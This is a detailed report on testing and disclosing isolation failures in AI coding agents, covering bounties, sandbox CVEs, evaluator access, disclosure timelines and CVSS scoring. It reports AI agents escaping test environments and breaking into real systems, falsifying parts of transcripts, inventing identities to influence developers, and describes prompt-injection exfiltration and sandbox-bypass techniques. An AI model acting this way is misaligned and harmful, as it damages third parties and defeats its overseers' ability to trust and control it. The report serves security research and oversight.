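Codex, Cursor and Claude Code rank differently depending on the measure. Of the three, Claude Code had the most reports in the survey and Codex had the fewest. At Berlin, Codex had the most new flaws and Claude had none. The results are compatible, but a buyer who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

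Products also get unequal attention. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman earned about $50,000 in bounties from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor. Those four vendors received 48 of the 81 reports, for an average of about $1,000 each, although some reports probably earned nothing. A researcher who needs the income has little reason to test an agent whose vendor pays no bounties, so that agent may have no reported failures because nobody has tested it. A researcher who found a valuable flaw in Codex might also have saved it for Berlin, where the first winning attack on Codex earned $40,000.

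*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examines the software underneath some agents' sandboxes. It compares five sandbox products on six measures, including their CVE records, how quickly they adopted security fixes, and how thoroughly developers tested the underlying software with malformed input. One product relied on libkrun, a small virtual machine program with no published CVEs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of the CVE ranking because nobody had tested it enough for the lack of CVEs to be evidence of security.

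Of the four products Andronchik and Lokhmakov ranked, arrakis had the best CVE record but did worst on a test of how many of 14 system features associated with past attacks a program inside the sandbox could reach. The program could reach 12 in arrakis but only 5 in gVisor, which has a worse CVE record. A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and arrakis has other protections that this test doesn't measure. Still, neither measure can replace the other, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine them into an overall score. A single score would make even less sense for coding agents, which differ more than these products do in what they let the model access and how often they ask the user.

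### Missing results and commercial interests

Most tests that find nothing never become public, because bounties don't reward them and conferences and company blogs have little reason to publish them. Suppose ten firms test the same sandbox and only one breaks it. Readers will probably see one article about a broken sandbox. The flaw it reports is real, but knowing about the nine failed attempts would help readers judge how hard it was to find.

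Many of the firms that publish findings, such as Pillar, Cymulate, grith and Trend Micro, also sell security products. That gives them a reason to describe flaws as dramatically as the evidence allows and to look for the kinds their products would catch. But they also have the skills and staff to find flaws, so excluding their work would leave very little published research.

Vendors, by contrast, have an interest in low counts, because a vendor that publishes few CVEs looks safer to anyone who counts them than one that documents every flaw. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman warn that when a coding agent has few CVEs, the reason is probably not a lack of vulnerabilities. They have their own interest in the matter, but their tables support the warning.

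### What patches and repeated findings establish

These biases mostly affect totals and comparisons. They matter much less to whether a particular flaw exists, because other people can check that. A vendor has little to gain by accepting a false report and changing its product, so a fix is evidence that the flaw was real, whatever Trend Micro's commercial interests. OpenAI has issued updates for two of the Codex contest flaws, one that allowed attacks through a project's Git settings and one that allowed them through a misread Git command. The Zero Day Initiative lists an update for a third, which an attacker could exploit through a malicious web page or file.

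A vendor's rejection of a report is weaker evidence against the finding than acceptance is for it, because vendors sometimes agree that an attack works but consider the risk the user's responsibility. Google did this when Lisichkin reported the Docker escape in Gemini CLI.

When separate teams find similar bugs in the same product, it is much less likely that one researcher misunderstood the product or used a strange setup. If the same mistake appears in products from several companies, the cause is probably something they share, such as Git or a common approach to checking commands. Repeated discoveries provide strong evidence for the flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The evidence is much weaker for smaller agents such as Tabnine or Zencoder, which each have a single report in the Black Hat tables.

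A patch proves that a flaw existed but gives little indication of how many are left. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a team broke Codex again at the contest in Ireland on 6 October 2026, less than a month after the advisories on the three Codex flaws. This shows that flaws remained after the earlier fixes, but one more contest success can't show whether Codex is getting safer.

Even a complete count of flaws wouldn't show how often criminals exploit them. Google's figures for all kinds of software, also reported by Infosecurity Magazine, show an average of 18 newly exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, while monthly disclosures ranged from about 5,000 to more than 10,000. Known exploitation was therefore well below 1% of disclosures. There is no comparable figure for coding agents. Their rate could be higher because an attacker may need only a misleading file in a project, or lower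 because criminals still have easier targets.

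## What do commissioned and government tests add?

Commissioned and government testers can get access that uninvited researchers rarely have, such as an unreleased version of a product or a copy with some safeguards switched off. In return, the vendor usually has a say in what they examine and what they publish. In 2025, a US government body used such access to find a serious flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Most of the outside work that OpenAI and Anthropic have invited since then concerns how models behave in training and inside the two companies. Uninvited researchers have done most of the testing of isolation in the products customers install.

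### The ChatGPT Agent test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI systems for the government. In July 2025, it tested ChatGPT Agent, which browsed the web and did other tasks on a remote computer that OpenAI supplied. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

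CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked their use. Its testers then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, which got past several AI-based protections. The full chain worked about 50% of the time. A tester looking only for conventional software flaws might have dismissed both, and a test of the model's resistance to prompt injection would not have found them. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search.

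OpenAI does not give the number of attempts behind the 50%. If the attack worked in 5 attempts out of 10, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes out of 100, it would narrow to about 40% to 60%. OpenAI clearly had to fix the flaws in either case, but the number of attempts would matter to anyone checking whether a later version was harder to attack.

The details also come only from OpenAI. NIST confirms that CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security issues, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for specifics. OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing flaw, but it had a reason to stress how fast it responded.

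OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI took four weeks to patch the Git command that let Codex's agent out of its sandbox, and Anthropic took 16 days to fix Claude Code's missing settings file. Direct contact between testers and engineers may explain part of the difference. But ChatGPT Agent ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could repair it without waiting for customers to install anything. The one-day repair is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a vendor can fix a desktop product.

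CAISI's team used its early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. The access did not lead to a fix before launch, but it may have made those attacks possible, since an outsider would have had to work out the architecture from the finished product.

### What special access changes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but it was testing safeguards against biological misuse. Its results are therefore not evidence about isolation. They do come with an unusually full description of special access. OpenAI gave the institute:

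- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse

OpenAI also switched off selected protections, including the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week from May to August, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described how the product's configuration had let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation.

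This access saved time and exposed failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find, but it also makes the results harder to apply to real attacks. By the end of testing, UK AISI set off many warnings while developing attacks that worked against the whole moderation system, so an attacker with an ordinary account would probably have lost the account before finishing. Testers with this kind of access have to report which protections were off.

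In an isolation test, removing the model's guardrails would let the tester concentrate on the boundary, much as Lisichkin did by instructing the agent openly. Access to source code and logs might help even more. When an attack fails, an uninvited tester often can't tell whether a rule blocked it or the model gave up, but a tester with the logs could check.

Testers also need the right program around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. After the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its production ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, according to CyberScoop. Testing the model alone could therefore overstate the product's danger. However, OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the result doesn't show that a boundary would hold if a prompt injection changed that tendency.

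Public accounts of similar joint tests on coding or desktop agents in 2026 are hard to find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published summaries of its work on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, but its evaluations measure what a model can do on its own. CAISI and UK AISI also took part in a contest with Gray Swan, the company whose benchmark Anthropic uses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that entrants in such contests develop new attacks on models and their defences, which tests resistance to hostile instructions rather than the security of a sandbox.

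Two other METR projects came closer to testing isolation. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it described a similar project in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Because both tests covered systems that the companies use to watch their own agents, customers can't infer from the results whether Claude Code or Codex would stay inside its sandbox on a laptop.

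### The review after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their report on the visit, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

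OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The review excluded the subjects most relevant to why the isolation failed: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

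Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the period under review to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official start as 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI had disclosed that related behaviour began in training in May and that the intrusion into its own infrastructure continued after 13 July, so the review left out the start of the behaviour and the end of the intrusion.

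Within those limits, OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents had exchanged messages. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

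The reviewers originally had two days, in which they would have relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. To check whether anything important was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any reviewer who depends on a vendor for data could use a similar check if the vendor supplies a second set of records to compare.

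The records weren't fully reliable, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. There was also too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

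METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. This exception seems reasonable, since they could not have done the analysis in six days without that access. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, and readers cannot assess those changes.

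OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and help identify improvements. That work seems to address more directly why the isolation failed, but the description comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before it was published and did not check its claims.

### When the evaluator's own test environment fails

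Testers also have to confine the agents they test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed anything, PBS reported.

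OpenAI described a similar failure in another of Irregular's tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target also shared its name with a real website. A model attacked the real site through a basic weakness, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials for it. Meta also blamed a configuration error by Irregular after Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet and breached an outside company, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. That article lists the Hugging Face attack as the first of the three incidents, but the attack came from tests OpenAI ran itself. ComplexDiscovery treats OpenAI's case with Irregular as a separate incident.

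Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no open issues, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular is right that no agent had to defeat a sandbox to reach the internet, but the isolation still failed, because the agents had internet access in an environment that was supposed to have none. The lack of sophistication is not reassuring, because it means an ordinary setup mistake was enough to put strangers' systems at risk.

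Dividing the three breaches by the 141,000 runs would not give a valid failure rate. Many of the runs may have used environments with no internet connection, and others may have given the model no reason to look beyond its target. The breaches also aren't evidence about the sandboxes in Claude Code or Codex, because the boundary that failed belonged to the test environment.

In one of its own tests, UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the vendors' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The agents, running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, took 19 actions that the institute had not authorised. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real open-source developers. According to ComplexDiscovery, UK AISI said that these attempts failed, that it found no resulting harm and that no model escaped its sandbox.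 Because the internet access was intentional, a stricter sandbox would have helped only if it had restricted what the agents could do online.

Irregular could have caught its mistake by trying to contact an outside address from inside the environment before the tests began. Evaluators can also avoid naming real websites by giving fictional targets names with endings that internet standards reserve for testing, such as ".test". CyberScoop reported that OpenAI has since promised to restrict network access in its tests and to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, with an automatic pause if nobody resolves it.

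Outside attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds a vendor's source code or unreleased models would have more to lose, so vendors have a legitimate reason to limit evaluators' access.

### Embedded evaluators

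In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to follow models through training, speak directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The first partner was the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

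Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's arrangement with METR avoids this problem because METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early discussions with Hugging Face.

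OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November. The table shows what the main partners of both companies plan to examine. Much of it concerns alignment, or whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Attacks on models, alignment and model safeguards | Anthropic pays; many details unsettled in September |
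| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; METR publishes the results |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
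| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;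 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the voluntary access but doesn't think the programme meets Altman's pledge.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also argued with evaluators about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over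 whole reports.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are an example of such a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits essential to the pilot. Uninvited researchers may have less information, but they can describe what happened on their own computers without a vendor's confirmation.

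None of these announcements commits an evaluator to testing the isolation of a coding or desktop agent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as an evaluation of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a focus on training and internal use. Accenture's work on "model safeguards" at Anthropic could in principle extend to Claude Code's sandbox or Cowork's virtual machine, but Anthropic doesn't say it will.

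METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to examine whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. That depends partly on what the agents can access, so METR might find isolation failures along the way. Those failures would be in the company's own setup, though, and customers run different software with different settings.

Embedded evaluators would also be well placed to test the products. OpenAI says they may receive source code and technical documentation and talk with the engineers responsible. With that access to Codex, they could read the code that decides which commands run outside the sandbox, whereas Fogel and Kalendarov's team had to infer the rules from outside. But Apollo's two planned reports cover training incentives, evaluations, internal deployment and whether subversion would be detectable, so they are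 unlikely to show whether Codex's sandbox contains the agent on a customer's computer.

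## What happens between a private report and a public advisory?

Researchers who find an isolation failure usually report it privately to the vendor first. In coordinated disclosure, they publish the flaw after a fix or an agreed period, which gives users time to update before attackers can read the details. The vendor makes most of the decisions in between, including whether the report is valid, when to release a fix and what to tell customers. The researcher's main way to pressure the vendor is to publish.

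| Stage | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The researcher | The report lacks steps that someone else can follow |
| Triage (deciding whether the report is valid and urgent) | The vendor, sometimes with help from a bounty platform | Staff close a real flaw as a duplicate or as out of scope |
| Reproduction | The vendor's engineers | The product has changed, or the attack depends on a model that behaves differently this time |
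| Severity score | The vendor first; others may add their own scores | Scorers assume different attackers and different harm |
| Fix | The vendor | The patch blocks only the route the researcher demonstrated |
| Bounty | The vendor | Someone else reported the flaw first, so the researcher earns nothing |
| CVE | An authorised numbering body, which may be the vendor | The number names a component that users don't recognise |
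| Advisory | The vendor | The vendor publishes none, or omits the settings that put users at risk |
| Publication | The researcher and the vendor, ideally together | The vendor never agrees to a date, or details appear before users can update |

A vendor can complete some of these stages and skip others. OpenAI paid for Lisichkin's Docker report, for example, but issued no CVE. So the lack of a CVE doesn't mean that the vendor rejected the report, and the public may not hear about a flaw that earned a bounty.

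### What the bounty programmes accept

Anthropic's bounty policy, adopted on 7 May 2026, requires researchers to supply a working demonstration and steps that staff can reproduce. Anthropic may close theoretical reports and false positives from scanners or AI tools. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a decision or a fix.

Requiring reproducible steps works better for a faulty path check than for an attack that depends on how the model responds. An attack that works one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing in all five of an engineer's attempts (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so the report should include the researcher's success rate and number of attempts.

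According to the policy, Anthropic was working on a broad fix for flaws that let commands run in Claude Code without the approval prompt. It still welcomed reports of such flaws, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix was going to cover them. One thorough fix is likely to be better than many small ones. However, researchers can't check whether unfinished work will cover a new finding, and Anthropic pays nothing for duplicates.

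The other note concerns a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. Anthropic considers the user who turned on the mode responsible if other programs on the computer then run those files. When the mode is on, this excludes many of the flaws that Pillar looks for.

Anthropic also classes reports on a research preview or beta as "non-core" for the first month after release. PromptArmor published its attack on Cowork two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, so the same finding would be non-core under the current rules. The bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks or harmful answers, which Anthropic asks researchers to email to a separate address.

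The other vendors' responses vary from report to report. OpenAI paid for two of Pillar's findings in Codex, but told Cymulate that prompt injection was out of scope. Microsoft declined Forever's report on VS Code's browser, while GitHub, which Microsoft owns, fixed Copilot's false address bar. Most of these decisions concerned different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the programmes. But even Lisichkin's near-identical Docker reports got different answers from Cursor, OpenAI and Google.

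### Guan's reports on Claude Code's network sandbox

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported two flaws in the part of Claude Code's sandbox that restricts network access. Both were in sandbox-runtime, a library that Anthropic also publishes separately.

The flaw he reported in November 2025 involved the list of allowed domains. An empty list was supposed to block all network access. But the library turned on its restrictions only if the list contained at least one domain, so an empty list left network access unrestricted.

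Guan reported this on 21 November. The GitHub user bendrucker had raised the same problem publicly three days earlier. Anthropic thanked bendrucker, not Guan, in the library's advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. The CVE number dates from 2 December, but the record became public on 4 December, according to OpenCVE's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025).

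The CVE record listed only the library. Guan also asked for a CVE for Claude Code, but Anthropic refused, saying "The root cause is in the library" (Lyons, 2026, *Even Claude agrees*). Guan pointed to a flaw in React, a widely used web library, where both React and Next.js, a product built on it, had received CVEs. The CVE Program later rejected the Next.js number as a duplicate, which weakens the comparison. Using a single number for a flaw in shared code is normal practice. But the company behind Next.js also published its own advisory, so its customers knew that the flaw affected them. Anthropic published no advisory for Claude Code, and its release notes described the change as a fix to how the proxy looked up addresses.

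The second flaw affected users who had used a wildcard to allow a group of addresses, such as all of one company's. The proxy checked the end of the requested hostname. If the hostname contained a null character, which marks the end of text, the operating system stopped reading there and connected to a different address from the one the proxy had approved. The path-check flaws in coding agents had a similar cause.

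According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, this flaw had existed since the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025. Anthropic said it had found the problem itself, published the corrected library code on 27 March 2026 and shipped the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding. The company issued no CVE or advisory, and Guan published his account on 20 May.

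Guan doesn't dispute Anthropic's dates, but he objects that users never learned that a boundary they had configured didn't work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that anyone could view the corrected code. The public code supports Anthropic's decision to treat the report as a duplicate, but it is a poor substitute for telling customers. Few users read changes to a library's code, but attackers have good reason to. By Anthropic's dates, the fix was also public for four days before Claude Code included it.

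Anthropic said version 2.1.88 fixed the flaw, but Guan described Claude Code as vulnerable until 2.1.90. An advisory would normally list the affected versions, so a company still running 2.1.88 or 2.1.89 would have had an official answer on whether it was vulnerable.

Guan told Lyons that "Shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users with a broken sandbox believe they have protection. The empty-list flaw fits this argument, since some users may have let Claude Code work near sensitive data because they thought they had turned the network off. The claim seems too strong for the wildcard flaw, because the sandbox still restricted file access and blocked ordinary requests to unapproved addresses, which gave some protection against an agent that merely makes a mistake.

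### From report to fix and publication

The table counts days from the researcher's report. It also includes the flaw in Antigravity's file search, which Pillar reported to Google earlier in 2026.

| Report | Date reported | Fix reached users | Days to fix | Details became public | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan: empty list of domains | 21 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 5 (3 for the library) | 4 December 2025, in the library's CVE record | 13 |
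| Guan: wildcard hostnames | 3 April 2026 | 31 March 2026 | −3 | 20 May 2026, in Guan's account | 47 |
| Pillar: Antigravity's file search | 6 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 53 | After the fix | More than 53 |

Three reports are too few to show that Anthropic is faster than Google. Fixing the empty-list flaw took only a few lines of code, and Anthropic had known about the wildcard flaw before Guan wrote. Because bendrucker had started a public discussion, some people could have learned of the empty-list flaw before Guan reported it.

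The time from report to fix also leaves out the period before the report, when users were already exposed. Counting from the sandbox's general release, the empty-list flaw lasted 37 days and the wildcard flaw lasted 162 days, if version 2.1.88 did fix it. Customers need these longer figures to judge whether their data might have leaked.

Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until they have its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it also refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. The request is reasonable while a fix is under way, but harder to defend once the vendor has declined the report or stopped replying. Anthropic declined Armadin's report 99 days before Armadin published, and Forever says OpenAI stopped replying.

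Anthropic also finds flaws in other organisations' software, and in those cases it waits for the vendor to act. Its rules for those cases, set out in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, generally don't cover reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic.

### One flaw, three severity scores

A CVSS score combines judgements about how hard an attack is and how much harm it does, so different people can score the same flaw very differently. CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, is an example.

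Claude Code let this tool fetch anything from huggingface.co without asking the user, but anyone can open an account there and publish files. An injected instruction could make the agent encode the user's data in its choice of which files to request from an attacker's page, and the attacker could then read the data from the site's public download counts. Anthropic had trusted the whole domain when only some of its pages deserved trust, much as Cowork had trusted every request to Anthropic's own address.

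The CVE Program's official record, *Claude Code* (2026), scores the flaw 6.0 under CVSS version 4.0. GitHub issued the record, which links to Anthropic's advisory. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the same flaw 9.1, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316*. Red Hat, a software company that distributes a copy of Claude Code, gave it a preliminary 5.3. NVD and Red Hat both used CVSS version 3.1, so the version can't explain the difference between their scores.

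The published formula for version 3.1 can show the effect of changing one judgement at a time. The table starts with NVD's assumptions and ends with Red Hat's.

| Assumptions about the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| The attacker can read and alter data, no user has to do anything, and the attack is easy | 9.1 |
| As above, but the attacker can only read data | 7.5 |
| In addition, a user has to take some action | 6.5 |
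| In addition, the attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | 5.3 |

The largest single drop comes from removing the attacker's ability to alter data. The official description mentions only stolen data, so NVD's judgement that the attacker can also alter it looks wrong. NVD's assumption that no user action is needed is also doubtful, because someone has to be running Claude Code on material the attacker has influenced. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24053 Detail*, which covers a different flaw in Claude Code, NVD works from publicly available information. Its analysts may therefore know less about a product than the vendor does, though they also have less reason to understate a flaw's severity.

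The official score of 6.0 is based on assumptions close to Red Hat's, namely that the attack only reads data, needs passive involvement from a user and works only under certain conditions. Version 3.1 lacks the separate entry that version 4.0 has for such conditions, so the same assumptions would give either 6.5 or 5.3 under version 3.1, depending on where the scorer puts those conditions. The change of version therefore explains little of the gap between 6.0 and 9.1.

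None of the three scores accounts for how likely a model is to follow the injected instruction, how many people use the affected feature, or whether criminals have exploited the flaw. The CVE Program's record contains a separate assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no exploitation as of 23 June 2026 and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack. A security team deciding what to patch first may find this assessment more useful than the difference between a score of 5 and a score of 6.

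Guan's empty-list flaw scored only 1.8, although it also let data leave the user's computer. That score is based on the assumptions that the attacker already has high privileges and gains access to little confidential information. Both are hard to apply to Claude Code, where a hostile instruction in a file may be enough to start the attack and the agent may be able to read passwords. They might make more sense for the library alone, because its developers can't know what others will run inside it. Guan thinks the score understates the risk to people who relied on the documented setting, and for Claude Code he is probably right. Four days after publication, NVD had not yet analysed the flaw, so readers had no second official score to compare.

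### Who assigns CVE numbers

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers. Many software companies do this for their own products, which is efficient but lets a company make the initial decision about whether its own mistake gets a number. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to a higher authority within the CVE Program.

GitHub assigned CVE-2025-66479 and CVE-2026-54316. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on 28 July 2026. If that role covers Anthropic's own products, the company could now assign a CVE number to a flaw in Claude Code without GitHub, but it would not have to number every flaw it fixes quietly.

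The role may have more to do with flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a plan to make leading AI companies CNAs, because their tools may find flaws faster than existing procedures can handle.

The system is already under strain. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the monthly number of high- and critical-severity CVEs rose to more than 3.5 times its previous record after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch's comparison alone doesn't show how many of those flaws AI discovered.

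The growing volume gives vendors reasonable grounds not to request a CVE number for every small bug, but it doesn't justify failing to request one when a security setting fails. A vendor can also publish an advisory without a CVE. Guan told Lyons that he could accept a vendor issuing no CVEs, but that "the advisory is a must".

### Automatic updates and the need for advisories

Claude Code normally updates itself, so many individual users don't need to act on an advisory. In the advisory for CVE-2026-54316, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic said that users on standard automatic updates already had the fix and that those who update by hand should install the latest version. An advisory can help attackers find people still running an old version, so a vendor may reasonably wait a few days for most users to update before publishing details.

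But automatic updates don't reach every copy. Red Hat included Claude Code 2.1.138 in OpenShift Dev Spaces, a product that companies use to set up programming environments. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, but Red Hat marked its own copy "Fix deferred". Its customers depended on a public record to learn that their version was affected. The same is true of companies that test each new version before letting staff install it, or that build a specific version into a container.

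Security teams also use scanners that compare installed programs with public lists of known flaws. These scanners may miss a flaw that has no CVE. They may also miss a CVE issued for a library if they detect Claude Code but not the library inside it. Guan made a related point about people, saying that most wouldn't know sandbox-runtime exists.

An update also cannot recover data that has already leaked. Guan advised anyone who had used a wildcard on a computer with credentials to "Treat that window as a potential exfiltration event". That means checking old network logs for unfamiliar destinations and replacing passwords and keys that the agent could have read. An organisation can do this only if it knows which versions and settings were affected and for how long. Anthropic could have published these details for the wildcard flaw in a few lines.

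### Legal protection for researchers

Testing an agent on one's own computer carries less legal risk than testing a company's servers, but it may still break the product's terms of use. Some isolation tests also involve the vendor's systems. PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, for instance, sent files to an account on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic's bounty policy includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. Researchers must do no more than they need to prove the flaw, keep no data they come across, and stay out of other people's accounts. They must not try to trick staff or demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith, and its promise can't bind other companies whose systems a test affects.

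Until 7 May 2026, Anthropic accepted new reports through a disclosure programme that was separate from its bounty and had its own safe harbour (Anthropic, 2026). The programme's written scope covered internet-facing systems, applications and websites, so a researcher testing a sandbox on a laptop couldn't be sure that the safe harbour applied. Anthropic now directs researchers to the bounty.

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice gave researchers some further reassurance by telling federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. A later government could withdraw this policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

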